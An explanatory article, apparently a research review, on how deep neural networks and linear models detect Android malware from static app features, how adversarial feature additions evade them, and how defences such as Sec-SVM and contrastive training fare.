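# Deep neural networks for Android malware detection: what they learn from app features and how they withstand adversarial evasion

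## Android apps, their features and adversarial examples

Android malware detection means deciding whether an Android app is malicious, usually before anyone installs it. Malicious apps send text messages to premium numbers, steal data or take control of the phone. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of more than 33 million blocked attacks in 2024. Analysts can write detection rules by hand, but they can write a rule for a new strain only after someone has studied it. Since the early 2010s, researchers have therefore trained statistical models on large collections of known good and bad apps. Many of these models are neural networks, which compute their own intermediate description of an app, layer by layer, before classifying it.

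Malware authors have an incentive to look for changes that make a detector classify their apps as benign without removing the harmful behavior. Doing this to a trained, deployed detector is called evasion. In the 2010s, researchers found that they could fool image-classifying neural networks with changes too small for a person to notice. It is harder to determine whether malware-detection networks and simpler models share this weakness, partly because apps are very different from images.

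### What an APK contains

An Android phone installs an app from an APK, a ZIP archive with everything the app needs at run time. Developers on Google Play now upload another format, the App Bundle, from which Google's servers build APKs. According to Android Developers' *Reduce your app size*, the manifest is the only mandatory file in the archive. The file classes.dex holds the app's bytecode, which is code compiled for Android's virtual machine rather than for a physical processor. Layouts, images and language strings make up the resources. An APK may also contain signature files and libraries for particular processors.

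An Android app's manifest is short but reveals much about the app. Android Developers' *Application fundamentals* explains that an app has no single starting point. The system starts the app's components individually and reads the manifest to find out which ones exist. An activity is a screen, a service does work in the background, a broadcast receiver reacts to system events such as a low battery, and a content provider shares data. The manifest also lists the permissions the app requests, the hardware it uses, and the intents (messages between components) to which it responds. An activity or service missing from the manifest can never run, so malware must declare the ones it uses. Broadcast receivers are an exception because code can register them later.

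### From an app to zeros and ones

Static analysis examines these files without running the app, while dynamic analysis runs the app and records its behaviour. Bhusal and Rastogi (2022) note in *Adversarial Patterns* that static analysis is fast and needs few resources, but is less effective when malware encrypts or obfuscates its code.

Most research on static detection still uses a method that Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues published in *Drebin* (2014). Their tool extracts text strings from an app's manifest and disassembled bytecode and groups them into eight sets. The set sizes in the table below come from *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016), in which Grosse, Papernot and colleagues trained neural networks on the same data. API calls in the table are calls to functions that Android provides.

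| Feature set | Source | Example | Distinct features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware components | manifest | camera, telephony | 4,513 |
| Requested permissions | manifest | SEND_SMS | 3,812 |
| App components | manifest | name of a service | 218,951 |
| Filtered intents | manifest | BOOT_COMPLETED | 6,379 |
| Restricted API calls | bytecode | a call that needs a permission | 733 |
| Used permissions | bytecode | a permission those calls exercise | 70 |
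| Suspicious API calls | bytecode | getDeviceId() | 315 |
| Network addresses | bytecode | a hostname or URL | 310,447 |

Grosse and colleagues give the total number of features as 545,333, although the sizes of the eight feature sets add up to 545,220. Each distinct string has a fixed position in an app's feature vector, with a 1 if the app contains that string and a 0 if it doesn't. For example, the vector for an app that texts premium numbers has a 1 for the SEND_SMS permission and for telephony hardware, and probably a 0 for the permission to delete packages.

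Nearly all of the vector is zeros. The average app in the Drebin data has 48 features and the average malicious app has 62, so even for malware fewer than one position in eight thousand holds a 1. Component names and network addresses make up 97% of all positions, and most of the addresses occur in only one app, so they don't help distinguish malware from benign apps. Later researchers prune most of the features. Haque and colleagues ran a Drebin-style extraction on about a million newer apps, got 9.69 million distinct strings and kept 4,561. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, kept 10,000, which cover a median of only 28% of an app's strings in the training year. In their data, 85% of the distinct strings from the test period never occurred in the training year, so the vector would have no position for them even without pruning.

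People choose the features in such a vector. Arp and colleagues decided that permissions and hostnames mattered and drew up the categories of suspicious calls. The vector records only whether each feature is present, so it omits the order of instructions, the number of times a call occurs and which function calls which. A network trained on it can learn how to weigh and combine the chosen features. Sequences of bytecode instructions are closer to raw input, as are the bytes of the file itself, which some researchers turn into greyscale pictures for image-classifying networks. A network trained on these inputs also has to learn which features to use.

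### Where the labels come from

Training a detector requires a label for every app, and a hundred thousand apps are too many to inspect by hand. Arp and colleagues sent theirs to VirusTotal, a web service that runs files through many antivirus scanners. They labelled an app malicious if at least two of ten chosen scanners detected it, and removed adware as a borderline case. That left 123,453 benign apps and 5,560 malicious ones, collected between August 2010 and October 2012 from Google Play, Chinese and Russian markets, and other sources such as malware forums.

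VirusTotal now combines more than 65 engines and returns a count of detections, so each researcher has to pick a threshold for labelling an app as malware. *MH-1M* (Bragança, Kreutz and colleagues, 2025) notes that one or two detections may be a false alarm and that researchers generally trust eight or more. Haque and colleagues label apps with zero detections as benign and those with four or more as malware, and discard those with one to three.

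Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond the TESSERACT* that a threshold of four detections discards over 56% of the apps with at least one detection in AndroZoo, an archive of more than 25 million APKs. The remaining malware, which several scanners already agree on, may well be easier to detect. When they rebuilt one popular dataset with a threshold of two instead of fifteen, a neural detector's score over the last 18 months fell from 0.84 to 0.68. On a second dataset, the threshold made no clear difference. They recommend two because it is the lowest count that gives stable labels. At any threshold, a detector trained this way learns to predict the verdicts of antivirus scanners, which are close to, but not the same as, the truth about whether an app is malicious.

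### The models

A linear classifier gives each feature a weight, positive if the feature points to malware and negative if it points to a benign app. The malware score is the sum of the weights of the features present, f(x) = Σ wₛ, and the classifier labels the app malicious if the score exceeds a threshold. Drebin uses a linear support vector machine (SVM), which picks the weights that leave the widest gap between the two classes. Each feature present adds the same amount to the score regardless of what else the app contains.

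A random forest combines many decision trees. Each tree classifies an app through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the app requests SEND_SMS or contacts a particular host. Training builds each tree from a random sample of the apps and chooses each test from a random subset of the features. The forest then takes the majority vote or the average of the trees' outputs. Because later tests in a tree depend on the results of earlier ones, a tree can respond to combinations of features.

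Boosted trees also combine decision trees, but train them in sequence. The first tree makes a rough prediction, and each later tree, perhaps hundreds in all, fits the errors that remain. The final score is the sum of the trees' outputs. LightGBM and XGBoost are the usual software.

A neural network passes the vector through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant (the bias) and applies an activation function, most often ReLU:

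z = Σ wⱼxⱼ + b, output = max(0, z)

The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Layers between the input and output are called hidden layers, and their values are the network's representation of the app. A final step, softmax, turns the last two numbers into probabilities for "benign" and "malicious" that add up to 1. The standard network of Grosse and colleagues has two hidden layers of 200 units each. With 545,333 input features, the first layer has about 109 million weights.

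Training adjusts a network's weights using the gradient, which measures how fast the error changes as each weight changes. The same calculation can be applied to the inputs, which lets an attacker find the features that would change the verdict fastest. Tree ensembles don't have such gradients because their scores change in jumps.

### Measuring a detector

Suppose a test set has 1,000 apps, 100 of them malicious. The detector flags 90 of the malicious apps and 18 of the 900 benign ones. Its detection rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 18/900, or 2%. Its accuracy is 97.2%, but a detector that never flags anything would still reach 90%, so many studies report F1, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the precision (the share of flagged apps that are malicious, here 90 of 108). F1 is about 0.87 in this example.

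An attacker now modifies the 90 detected apps and gets 54 of them past the detector. The attack success rate is 54/90, or 60%, and the detection rate drops to 36%. The attack success rate excludes the ten apps that the detector had already missed.

F1 depends on the proportion of malware in a dataset, so an F1 from one dataset is a poor guide to an F1 from another. If 500 of the thousand apps were malicious and the two error rates stayed the same, F1 would be 0.94. Chow and colleagues measured this effect on DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses Drebin features. Its F1 averaged over time was 0.61 when 42% of the apps were malware and 0.44 when 10% were, with the same number of malicious apps in both collections.

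Trained detectors also become less accurate because apps change over time (temporal drift). Haque and colleagues trained four models on apps from 2013 and 2014. On unseen apps from those years, the neural network had an F1 of 97% and the linear SVM 95%. On apps from 2018 to 2025, they averaged 48% and 42%, with very large differences between years, while LightGBM and XGBoost, both boosted-tree models, averaged 47% and 43%. *McNdroid* (2026) reports large performance losses for static, graph-based and run-time features alike, though the most distant years were not always the worst. The usual remedy is active learning, in which the detector selects a small set of new apps for human labelling and is regularly retrained on them. Herzog and colleagues simulate an analyst who labels the 400 apps the detector is least certain about each month.

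### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed just enough to flip the classifier's decision. If F is the classifier and x the app's feature vector, the attacker looks for the change δ that minimizes ‖δ‖ while F(x + δ) ≠ F(x). Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and how researchers measure it depends on the kind of input. For images, they often limit the largest change to any single pixel. That limit is meaningless for app features, because each feature is either absent or present and every change to one has size exactly 1. Grosse and colleagues count the changed features instead.

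Nobody can directly compute the fewest changes needed to fool a large neural network, so attacks approximate that number and researchers set a cap. Grosse and colleagues allowed 20 changes, to keep an app of ordinary size within the normal range. An average malicious app would go from 62 features to 82, and a quarter of the malware in the data has 83 or more. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) argue in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* that such a cap matters less when the attacker modifies real apps. They have a point, since people don't look at a feature vector the way they look at a photograph, and the attacker instead has to preserve the app's behaviour.

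The need to preserve an app's behaviour is also why most studies allow only additions. Removing a permission or a call may break the malicious function that depends on it, whereas an addition can leave the existing code unchanged. In the feature vector, this means that only changes from 0 to 1 are allowed. This restriction is a simplification, as Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that removal and obfuscation are feasible but leave them out of scope. A detector that withstands every addition may therefore still fail against other changes.

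A feature-space attack changes only an app's feature vector, while a problem-space attack changes the app itself, which must still work afterwards. Pierazzi and colleagues describe the gap between the two with a mapping φ from apps to vectors. Many different apps share a vector, and some vectors correspond to no app. φ is also not differentiable, so an attacker cannot use its gradient to work back from a vector to an app. Changing the app may also introduce features the attacker did not intend. Feature-space results therefore tend to overstate the danger, and a realistic attack must meet further conditions, including that the altered app looks plausible and survives routine preprocessing.

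Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. A white-box attacker has its internals, including its weights, and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can use only the model's outputs, but may train a stand-in model, called a surrogate, and hope that an attack on the surrogate transfers to the real model.

The most common defence is adversarial training, in which the defender adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data. Its effectiveness depends on which attacks produced those examples. In *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, Berger (2022) found that retraining Android detectors on feature-space attacks helped little, or not at all, against problem-space attacks, which modify the apps themselves, but that retraining on one problem-space attack sometimes helped against others.

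## Drebin, a linear detector, and why a few changes defeat it

For more than a decade, researchers have compared new Android malware detectors with Drebin. Arp and colleagues designed it to run on the phone, so the model had to be small and fast, and they wanted to show users the reasons for each verdict. Rules that combine features, such as a certain permission together with a certain piece of hardware, would have suited them best, but these are hard to infer from real data. The team instead chose a linear SVM, which adds up the evidence feature by feature, making Drebin's verdicts easy both to explain and to overturn.

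### Training and accuracy

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, write Drebin's score as f(x) = Σ wₖxₖ + b, where wₖ is the weight of feature k, xₖ its entry in the feature vector and b a constant. An app counts as malware if f(x) is at least 0. Training looks for the weights that solve

minimize ½ Σ wₖ² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

The second sum runs over the training apps, with yᵢ = +1 for malware and −1 for benign apps. An app adds nothing to this sum if its score is on the correct side of zero by at least 1. Otherwise, it adds the shortfall. The first sum keeps the weights small, and C sets the balance between the two sums. Raising a malicious app's score beyond 1 doesn't reduce the second sum, so training doesn't favor scores far above 1, which would be harder for an attacker to bring below zero.

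Arp and colleagues trained Drebin on a random two-thirds of their apps, tested it on the rest and repeated this ten times. On average, it detected 93.9% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%. Earlier static methods detected between 10% and 50% at the same false positive rate. Only one of ten antivirus scanners did better, detecting 96.4%, and the weakest detected 4%. The comparison is a little uneven because those scanners had supplied the labels and flagged at most 0.3% of the benign apps, compared with Drebin's 1%. In *Quantifying the Impact of Adversarial Evasion Attacks* (2017), Abaid, Kaafar and Jha rebuilt Drebin from the published description and data, and their copy detected 92% of the malware.

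A random split makes detection easier because some training apps are newer than the test apps. Arp (2019) later reported a year-by-year test with a growing training set in *Efficient and Explainable Detection of Mobile Malware with Machine Learning*. At the same false positive rate, the detection rate was 38% for 2011, 74% for 2012 and 86% or 87% for each year from 2013 to 2015.

Drebin's weights show how much each feature adds to or subtracts from an app's score. For FakeInstaller, a malware family that sends texts to premium numbers, the features that raised the score most were a call that sends texts (average weight 1.12), the SEND_SMS permission (0.84) and telephony hardware (0.57). The weights also explain Drebin's mistakes. It missed most of the Gappusin family, whose members mainly download other malware and so have few suspicious features of their own. The benign apps it flagged mostly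 used text messages and sensitive data, and often had very few features typical of benign apps.

Features typical of benign apps lower the score, and a malware author can add them too. Arp and colleagues acknowledged this in 2014 and suggested that frequent retraining could limit the damage, but they didn't measure it. Herzog and colleagues trace the idea to Lowd and Meek's work on spam filters more than twenty years ago, in which adding a few "good words" from legitimate mail got spam past the filter. Demontis and colleagues, who include two of Drebin's original authors, were the first to study carefully targeted attacks on Drebin.

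### The cheapest attack on a linear score

Suppose an attacker knows the weights and may only add features. Adding a set A of features that the app doesn't yet have changes the score to

f(x′) = f(x) + Σ wₖ, summed over the features in A

For any number of additions m, the biggest possible drop therefore comes from the m most negative weights among the absent features. Replacing any of these with a feature further down the list can't lower the score any more. The attacker sorts the negative weights, starting with the most negative, w₍₁₎ ≤ w₍₂₎ ≤ …, and adds features in that order. The fewest additions that work is the smallest m for which

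f(x) + w₍₁₎ + … + w₍ₘ₎ < 0

This answer is exact, unlike the approximations used against large neural networks, and costs no more than a sort.

If an app has a score of 2.0 and the most negative weights among its absent features are −0.9, −0.8 and −0.5, adding those three features in order lowers the score to 1.1, then 0.3, then −0.2, and the detector classifies the app as benign. No two additions would be enough, because even the best two leave the score at 0.3.

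Deleting a feature with weight +0.7 lowers the score by 0.7, just as adding one with weight −0.7 does, so an attacker who can do both ranks all permitted changes by how much each lowers the score. Demontis and colleagues tested attacks that only added features and attacks that also removed them, but they never removed manifest features, because an app needs those to work.

Abaid and colleagues tested such attacks by editing the feature vectors of 1,010 malicious apps that their copy of Drebin detected. With fewer than 25 changes per app, a fully informed attacker reduced the detection rate from 100% to 0%. An attacker who did not know the training data, features or algorithm still reduced it to 12%, using a surrogate model built from guesses. Knowing the algorithm made little difference. Another linear model served as a good surrogate, presumably because two linear models trained on similar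 apps rank the features in a similar order.

These attacks were much more effective when the attacker could add features as well as remove them. An attacker who knew only the training data reduced the detection rate to 55% by removing features, and to 0% by also adding them. In some of the removal-only attacks, the detection rate rose again as the attacker made more changes. Once an app had no incriminating features left to remove, the attacker began removing features with negative weights, which raised the app's score again.

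### Why even weights help

Now suppose no weight may exceed 0.3 in size. From the same starting score of 2.0, six additions lower the score by at most 1.8, to 0.2, so the attacker needs a seventh to reach −0.1. In general, if no weight is larger than c in size, evasion takes more than f(x)/c changes.

But the limit in this example also applies to the weights that point to malware. If b is zero, an app needs at least seven such features to reach a score of 2.0. If a defender halves b and every weight, all scores halve and the attacker needs exactly as many changes as before, so the number of changes depends on how large the biggest weights are compared with the rest.

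Demontis and colleagues put this into a bound. They define a classifier's sensitivity as the drop in the score per changed feature. If the weights are in descending order of absolute size, then for K changes

(f(x) − f(x′)) / K ≤ (|w₍₁₎| + … + |w₍K₎|) / K ≤ |w₍₁₎|

The largest absolute weight thus limits how much changing a single feature can alter the detector's score. Dividing all weights by the sum of their absolute values makes models comparable. The largest absolute weight then lies between 1/d, when all d features have equal absolute weights, and 1, when only one feature has a nonzero weight.

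Drebin's ordinary training already evens out the weights somewhat, because it penalizes their squares. If two features always occur together, giving each a weight of 0.5 adds 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 to the penalty, while giving one of them a weight of 1 adds 1. A penalty on absolute values would be the same in both cases, and in practice it tends to keep only one of the two features. When Arp compared these penalties on the 2015 apps, the squared penalty kept about 205,000 of 3.2 million features and the absolute one about 9,000. Their detection rates were almost identical, at 87% and 88%. The smaller model seems preferable when there is no attacker, especially on a phone, but its verdicts depend on far fewer features, so a few changes can do more harm. Demontis and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between security and sparsity.

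### Sec-SVM

Their own detector, Sec-SVM, solves the same training problem as Drebin with one extra condition:

lower limit ≤ wₖ ≤ upper limit, for every feature k

The training algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps and, after each step, sets any weight outside the limits back to the nearest limit. A highly predictive feature can't get all the weight that ordinary training would give it, so the algorithm gives more weight to other features that carry similar information. Tighter limits cause more weights to end up exactly at a limit.

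Theory also supports limiting the largest weight. Demontis and colleagues cite a proof by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor that training an SVM with a penalty on its weights is equivalent to training it against a particular kind of worst-case noise. The squared penalty corresponds to noise that shifts every feature a little. An attacker who changes a few features completely produces a different kind of noise, which corresponds to a penalty on the largest weight.

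Demontis and colleagues chose the weight limits by testing sizes of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 in each direction. They scored each pair of limits by adding the detection rate without an attack to one-hundredth of the average detection rate under a simulated worst-case attack. They kept the second term small to avoid an unnecessary loss of accuracy when there is no attack. The procedure gave a tighter limit for weights that point to benign apps than for weights that point to malware. Adding features therefore does less to evade Sec-SVM, and the attacks on it mostly removed features.

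The experiments used 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps from the Drebin data and kept the 10,000 most informative features. In each of ten runs, the detectors were trained on 30,000 apps, another 30,000 were reserved for attackers who had to train a surrogate, and the rest were used for testing. The experiments also included an older method that evens out weights by averaging 50 linear SVMs, each trained on a random 80% of the apps and half of the features.

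| | Drebin | Average of 50 SVMs | Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weight (absolute size) | about 2.5 | about 1 | 0.5 |
| Changes that bring detection down to 60% | 2 | not stated | 15 |

The second row is for an attacker who knows the weights, at a false positive rate of 1%. Two changes can lower Drebin's score by about 5, while training only requires a score of 1. Demontis and colleagues describe an improvement of about ten times, but going from 2 changes to 15 is a factor of 7.5. Sec-SVM also spreads its weight more evenly. The feature that the attack changed most often held 0.25% of the total weight in Drebin and 0.04% in Sec-SVM. If 10,000 features had equal weights, each would hold 0.01%.

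Sec-SVM also stayed clearly ahead of the other models when attackers had to train a surrogate on other apps. Changes that don't target the detector did little harm to any model. When Demontis and colleagues ran malware through a commercial obfuscation tool, every detector still caught at least 90% of it.

### What even weights cost

Without an attack, Sec-SVM detected slightly less malware than Drebin. Some loss is expected, because the limits rule out the weights that fit the training data best. More even weights don't always reduce accuracy, though. The average of 50 SVMs had more even weights than Drebin and the best detection rate, above 96%, but it was easier to evade than Sec-SVM. A version of Sec-SVM that used only manifest features, which the attacker couldn't remove, did significantly worse than the others even without an attack. On apps from 2022 to 2024, Herzog and colleagues also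 found that Drebin did better than Sec-SVM before any attack, with an F1 of 30.5% against 26.9%.

Evenly distributed weights raise the number of changes an attacker needs, but they don't make evasion impossible. Demontis and colleagues acknowledge this, and call Sec-SVM's results against well-informed attackers a possible weakness. They also tested an attacker who knows only how common each feature is in malware and in benign apps, and who makes the malware's vectors resemble the benign ones. This attack needed more changes than the others, but after enough of them the two kinds of vector became so similar that no classifier using these features could have told them apart well, however it was trained. They argue that so many changes would be hard to make in a real app without breaking it or leaving traces.

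Their results are dated, since the malware in them is from 2012 or earlier. Both detectors did worse in later tests. In the 2025 competition described in *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025), changing 25 features cut the detection rate to 0.5% for Drebin and 15% for Sec-SVM. In the 2026 benchmark by Herzog and colleagues, a white-box attack added benign code to the malicious apps each detector had caught, and all of them then evaded it.

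## What a feed-forward network learns from Drebin's features

Drebin gives each feature a fixed weight regardless of an app's other features, whereas a neural network can make one feature's effect depend on the others. In 2016, Grosse and colleagues knew of no public malware detector that applied a neural network to static features, so they trained their own on the Drebin data. Later researchers call this network DeepDrebin and use it as a standard baseline.

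Grosse and colleagues chose a feed-forward network in which every unit takes input from all the units in the previous layer. Image networks rely on the fact that a shape can appear anywhere in a picture, and text networks rely on word order. Drebin's feature vector has no such structure. A hostname may be next to a permission, and reordering the positions in the same way for every app would lose no information.

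### From features to a verdict

Let x be an app's feature vector, with its 545,333 zeros and ones. The network computes

h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

g = ReLU(W₂h + b₂)

z = W₃g + b₃

W₁, W₂ and W₃ are tables of weights, b₁, b₂ and b₃ are lists of biases, and ReLU acts on each number separately. The two hidden layers, h and g, hold 200 numbers each. The output z has only two numbers, z₀ for benign and z₁ for malicious, and softmax turns them into a probability:

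P(malicious) = e^z₁ / (e^z₀ + e^z₁) = 1 / (1 + e^−s), where s = z₁ − z₀

The network labels the app malicious if this probability exceeds 50%, which happens exactly when s is above 0. The difference s therefore plays the same role as Drebin's f(x). If s is 2, for example, the probability is 88%.

W₁ has one row for each of the 200 units and one column for each feature. Multiplying it by a vector of zeros and ones picks out the columns of the features present and adds them up:

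W₁x = Σ wₛ, summed over the features s that the app has

In Drebin, wₛ is a single number, while in DeepDrebin it is a column of 200 numbers. Herzog and colleagues call this column the feature's embedding and describe the first layer as a lookup table of embeddings followed by a sum. To confirm this, they rewrote trained networks so that each feature entered separately and the addition came afterwards, and got exactly the same results without retraining. For an average malicious app, the network adds 62 columns, and the later layers receive only the resulting 200 numbers. Because positive and negative entries can cancel in the sum, an attacker can hide malicious features by adding others.

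Nearly all of the network's weights belong to these embeddings, since W₂ has only 40,000 weights and W₃ only 400. But many of the embeddings are close to useless. The gradient for a feature's column is zero for every app that lacks the feature, so only apps that have the feature change its column during training. A hostname that occurs in one training app has its embedding trained on that app alone. With plain gradient descent, a feature that occurs only in test apps keeps its random starting values. When Grosse and colleagues filtered out rare features, even their mildest filter left only 177,438 of the 545,333 features.

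The network was also trained with dropout, which sets a random half of each hidden layer's outputs to zero at every step. This is meant to stop the network from fitting the training apps too closely. Because no unit can depend on any single unit in the layer before, useful information tends to spread over many units, which makes it harder to say what any one of them does.

### A pattern that no linear score can express

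Suppose an app is malicious if it requests the SEND_SMS permission and has an intent filter that starts it when the phone boots, or if it requests permission to read contacts and contains a certain hostname. Each of these four features is harmless on its own.

The vectors (1,1,0,0) and (0,0,1,1) are then malicious, while (1,0,1,0) and (0,1,0,1) are benign. The two malicious vectors add up to (1,1,1,1), and so do the two benign ones. For any linear score f(x) = Σ wₖxₖ + b, this means

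f(1,1,0,0) + f(0,0,1,1) = w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ + 2b = f(1,0,1,0) + f(0,1,0,1)

If f classified all four apps correctly, both scores on the left would be at least 0 and both on the right would be below 0. The left side would then be greater than the right, but they are equal, so no such f exists. Moving the threshold only changes b, and limiting the weights, as Sec-SVM does, only narrows the choice of f.

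A network with one hidden layer of two units solves the problem:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x₃ + x₄ − 1)

s = h₁ + h₂ − 0.5

| App | h₁ | h₂ | s | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,0,0) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | malicious |
| (0,0,1,1) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | malicious |
| (1,0,1,0) | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | benign |
| (0,1,0,1) | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | benign |
| (1,1,1,1) | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | malicious |

The unit h₁ is 1 if the app has both features 1 and 2, and 0 otherwise. The unit h₂ does the same for features 3 and 4. The network therefore classifies all sixteen possible apps correctly.

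Features 1 and 2 both have the embedding (1,0) here, and features 3 and 4 have (0,1). Adding embeddings is still a linear operation. The ReLU is what makes the difference, because it gives an output of 0 whether an app has neither feature of a pair or only one, and a positive output once it has both. Without a ReLU, stacking layers would gain nothing, since

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

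is just another linear function of x.

A linear model could also solve the problem if someone gave it x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ as extra features. But 545,333 features form about 149 billion pairs, and someone would have to know which pairs matter. A network has to learn its combinations from the data, and training isn't guaranteed to find them. Arp and colleagues thought such rules were hard to infer from this same data.

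The example also doesn't prove that detecting real malware requires combinations of features. Many apps in the Drebin data have a hostname or component name that occurs in no other app, so a linear model can label most training apps correctly by memorizing those unique features, which doesn't help with new apps. But Drebin, which is linear, did well on new apps too. At a false positive rate of 1%, using combinations could raise its detection rate by only about six percentage points.

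### What more layers add

One hidden layer is enough to combine features, so the need to combine them doesn't justify a deeper network. The usual argument for depth, which Grosse and colleagues repeat, is that successive layers extract a hierarchy of representations. In an image network, early layers might respond to edges and later ones to whole objects. In a malware detector, the first layer might respond to a pair of permissions and the second to a typical way of stealing data.

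Their own results give this idea little support. They trained 36 networks with one to four hidden layers and 10 to 300 units per layer. They also varied the share of malware in the training batches, because only 4.3% of the apps in the data are malicious. The networks in this table have 200 units per layer and were trained on batches containing 40% malware.

| Detector | Accuracy | Malware missed | Benign apps flagged |
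|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 97.83% | 8.06% | 1.86% |
| Two hidden layers | 96.6% | 8.13% | 3.19% |
| Three hidden layers | 97.69% | 10.34% | 1.91% |
| Four hidden layers | 97.42% | 13.08% | 2.07% |
| Drebin | not stated | 6.1% | 1% |

The network with one hidden layer has the lowest error rate in both columns, and the share of missed malware rises with every added layer. The accuracies look close together, but a detector that never flagged anything would reach 95.7% on these data.

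The share of malware in training made a bigger difference than the number of layers. When it rose from 10% to 50%, the two-layer network missed 6.37% of malware instead of 17.18%, but flagged 3.96% of benign apps instead of 0.32%. At 50%, the one-layer network was no longer better on both measures. It missed 5.41% of malware and flagged 4.06% of benign apps, while the four-layer network missed 12.37% and flagged 2.01%. Grosse and colleagues found no clear trend for layer width either.

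None of the 36 networks matched Drebin on both error rates. Five missed less malware than Drebin, but each flagged more than 4% of the benign apps. Two flagged fewer benign apps but missed over 17% of the malware. The other 29 were worse on both rates. The comparison slightly favors Drebin, because Grosse and colleagues chose their training settings from experience, without a thorough search, and expected more tuning to help a lot. They also didn't adjust each network's threshold to a false positive rate of 1%, the rate at which Arp and colleagues had measured Drebin.

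Chance in training also affects such results. *DeepXplore* (2017), a software-testing study, retrained three of the 36 networks on a random two-thirds of the same data. Their accuracies differed from the originals' by 0.03 to 0.32 percentage points, so the gap of 0.14 points between one and three layers is too small to mean much. The five-point gap in missed malware between one and four layers is harder to attribute to chance, but a single run of each network can't rule it out.

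*DL-Droid* (2019) reports a slight advantage for a third hidden layer in networks trained on a different kind of feature, behaviour recorded while apps ran on real phones. Networks with two hidden layers had weighted F-measures (averages of F1 over the two classes) between 0.909 and 0.960, and the best network, with three layers of 200 units, reached 0.963. With another method of generating input to the apps, the best network had layers of 300, 100 and 300 units and scored 0.958. These results don't suggest that networks learn a richer hierarchy of features as they get deeper.

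The ability to combine features may matter more on recent apps. When Herzog and colleagues tested detectors on apps from 2022 to 2024, with monthly retraining and the same 10,000 features for each, DeepDrebin had an F1 of 37.5% and Drebin 30.5%. A random forest, which can also respond to combinations, had 38.3%. These results are consistent with a linear score missing something in newer malware. But the detectors also differ in how they train and which apps they select for labelling, so we can't attribute the whole seven-point gap between DeepDrebin and Drebin to combinations.

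### Arranging apps by malware family

Ordinary training penalizes only wrong verdicts, so the hidden layers can arrange apps in any way that gets the verdicts right. Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, also constrained the arrangement itself, to cope with temporal drift. In their data, the F1 of a detector trained on one year of apps fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months.

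In their hierarchical contrastive classifier, an encoder passes the Drebin features through layers of 512, 384 and 256 units to produce a 128-number embedding. This embedding represents the whole app, unlike the single-feature embeddings in DeepDrebin's first layer. A smaller network with two hidden layers of 100 units then uses it to classify the app as malicious or benign.

The encoder learns from pairs of apps. If d is the distance between the embeddings of two apps and m a fixed margin, the cost of a pair depends on the labels:

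| Pair | Cost |
|---|---|
| Two malicious apps from the same family | d |
| Two malicious apps from different families, or two benign apps | max(0, d − m) |
| A malicious app and a benign one | max(0, 2m − d) |

With m = 1, two apps from the same family that are 0.3 apart have a loss of 0.3. Two apps from different malware families have a loss of zero unless they are more than 1 apart. A malicious and a benign app should be at least 2 apart, so at a distance of 1.5 their loss is 0.5. For each app, the method averages the losses within each row of the table and adds the three averages. The full training loss also includes the usual classification error, weighted so that neither part dominates. If training succeeds, the malware forms one large cluster with a tight group for each family, and the benign apps form another cluster well away from it.

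The word "hierarchical" refers to the labels, which divide apps into malicious and benign and then divide the malicious ones into families, not to layers that extract increasingly complex features. The loss function uses only the encoder's final output, so Chen and colleagues could have applied it to a single-layer encoder. It requires a family name for every malicious app, which they took from a tool that summarizes the names given by antivirus scanners.

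CADE, an earlier contrastive method, treats apps from two different malware families as no more alike than a malicious app and a benign one. Chen and colleagues trained one encoder with CADE and another with the hierarchical method, using benign apps and two malware families, then gave both encoders apps from a third family, admogo. In a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, the CADE encoder placed about half of the admogo apps in or near the benign region, while the hierarchical encoder placed them with the other malware.

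That example is one family in a flattened picture, and another family turned out differently. In June 2014, the hierarchical classifier missed every app from a ransomware family called Mecor, which made up 47% of the malware it missed that month. Its rule for choosing apps to label had picked some of the Mecor apps, so its F1 recovered from 0.83 to 0.94 in July. A linear SVM with a different selection rule also missed every Mecor app, but it picked none for labelling and did poorly for the rest of the year. The arrangement by family therefore doesn't ensure that a new family is placed among the malware, though it may help identify apps for an analyst to check.

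With 200 newly labelled apps a month, the average F1 scores were:

| Detector | Apps from 2013–2018 | Apps from 2020–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 88.5% | 70.2% |
| Plain network, retrained from scratch each month | 87.0% | 68.5% |
| Plain network, training continued each month | 88.5% | 70.0% |
| Hierarchical contrastive classifier | 92.7% | 80.5% |

The plain network resembles DeepDrebin, with two hidden layers of 100 units. On Drebin's features, it did no better than the linear SVM, which is somewhat at odds with the seven-point lead that Herzog and colleagues measured on later apps.

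The contrastive classifier has a larger network, a different loss and its own selection rule, and any of these could contribute to its lead. When Chen and colleagues replaced the hierarchical loss with an ordinary contrastive one and kept the selection rule, F1 on the older apps dropped from 92.7% to 91.6%, so the family hierarchy adds about one point there.

A better test of the representation is to give the same simple classifier either the raw features or the learned embedding. With an SVM and the same selection rule, replacing the raw features with the embedding raised F1 from 88.2% to 90.2% on the older apps and from 69.9% to 80.3% on the newer ones. The encoder evidently made malware easier for an SVM to separate from benign apps. With only 50 labels a month, though, the embedding did slightly worse on the older apps, with an F1 of 86.0% against 87.6% for the raw features.

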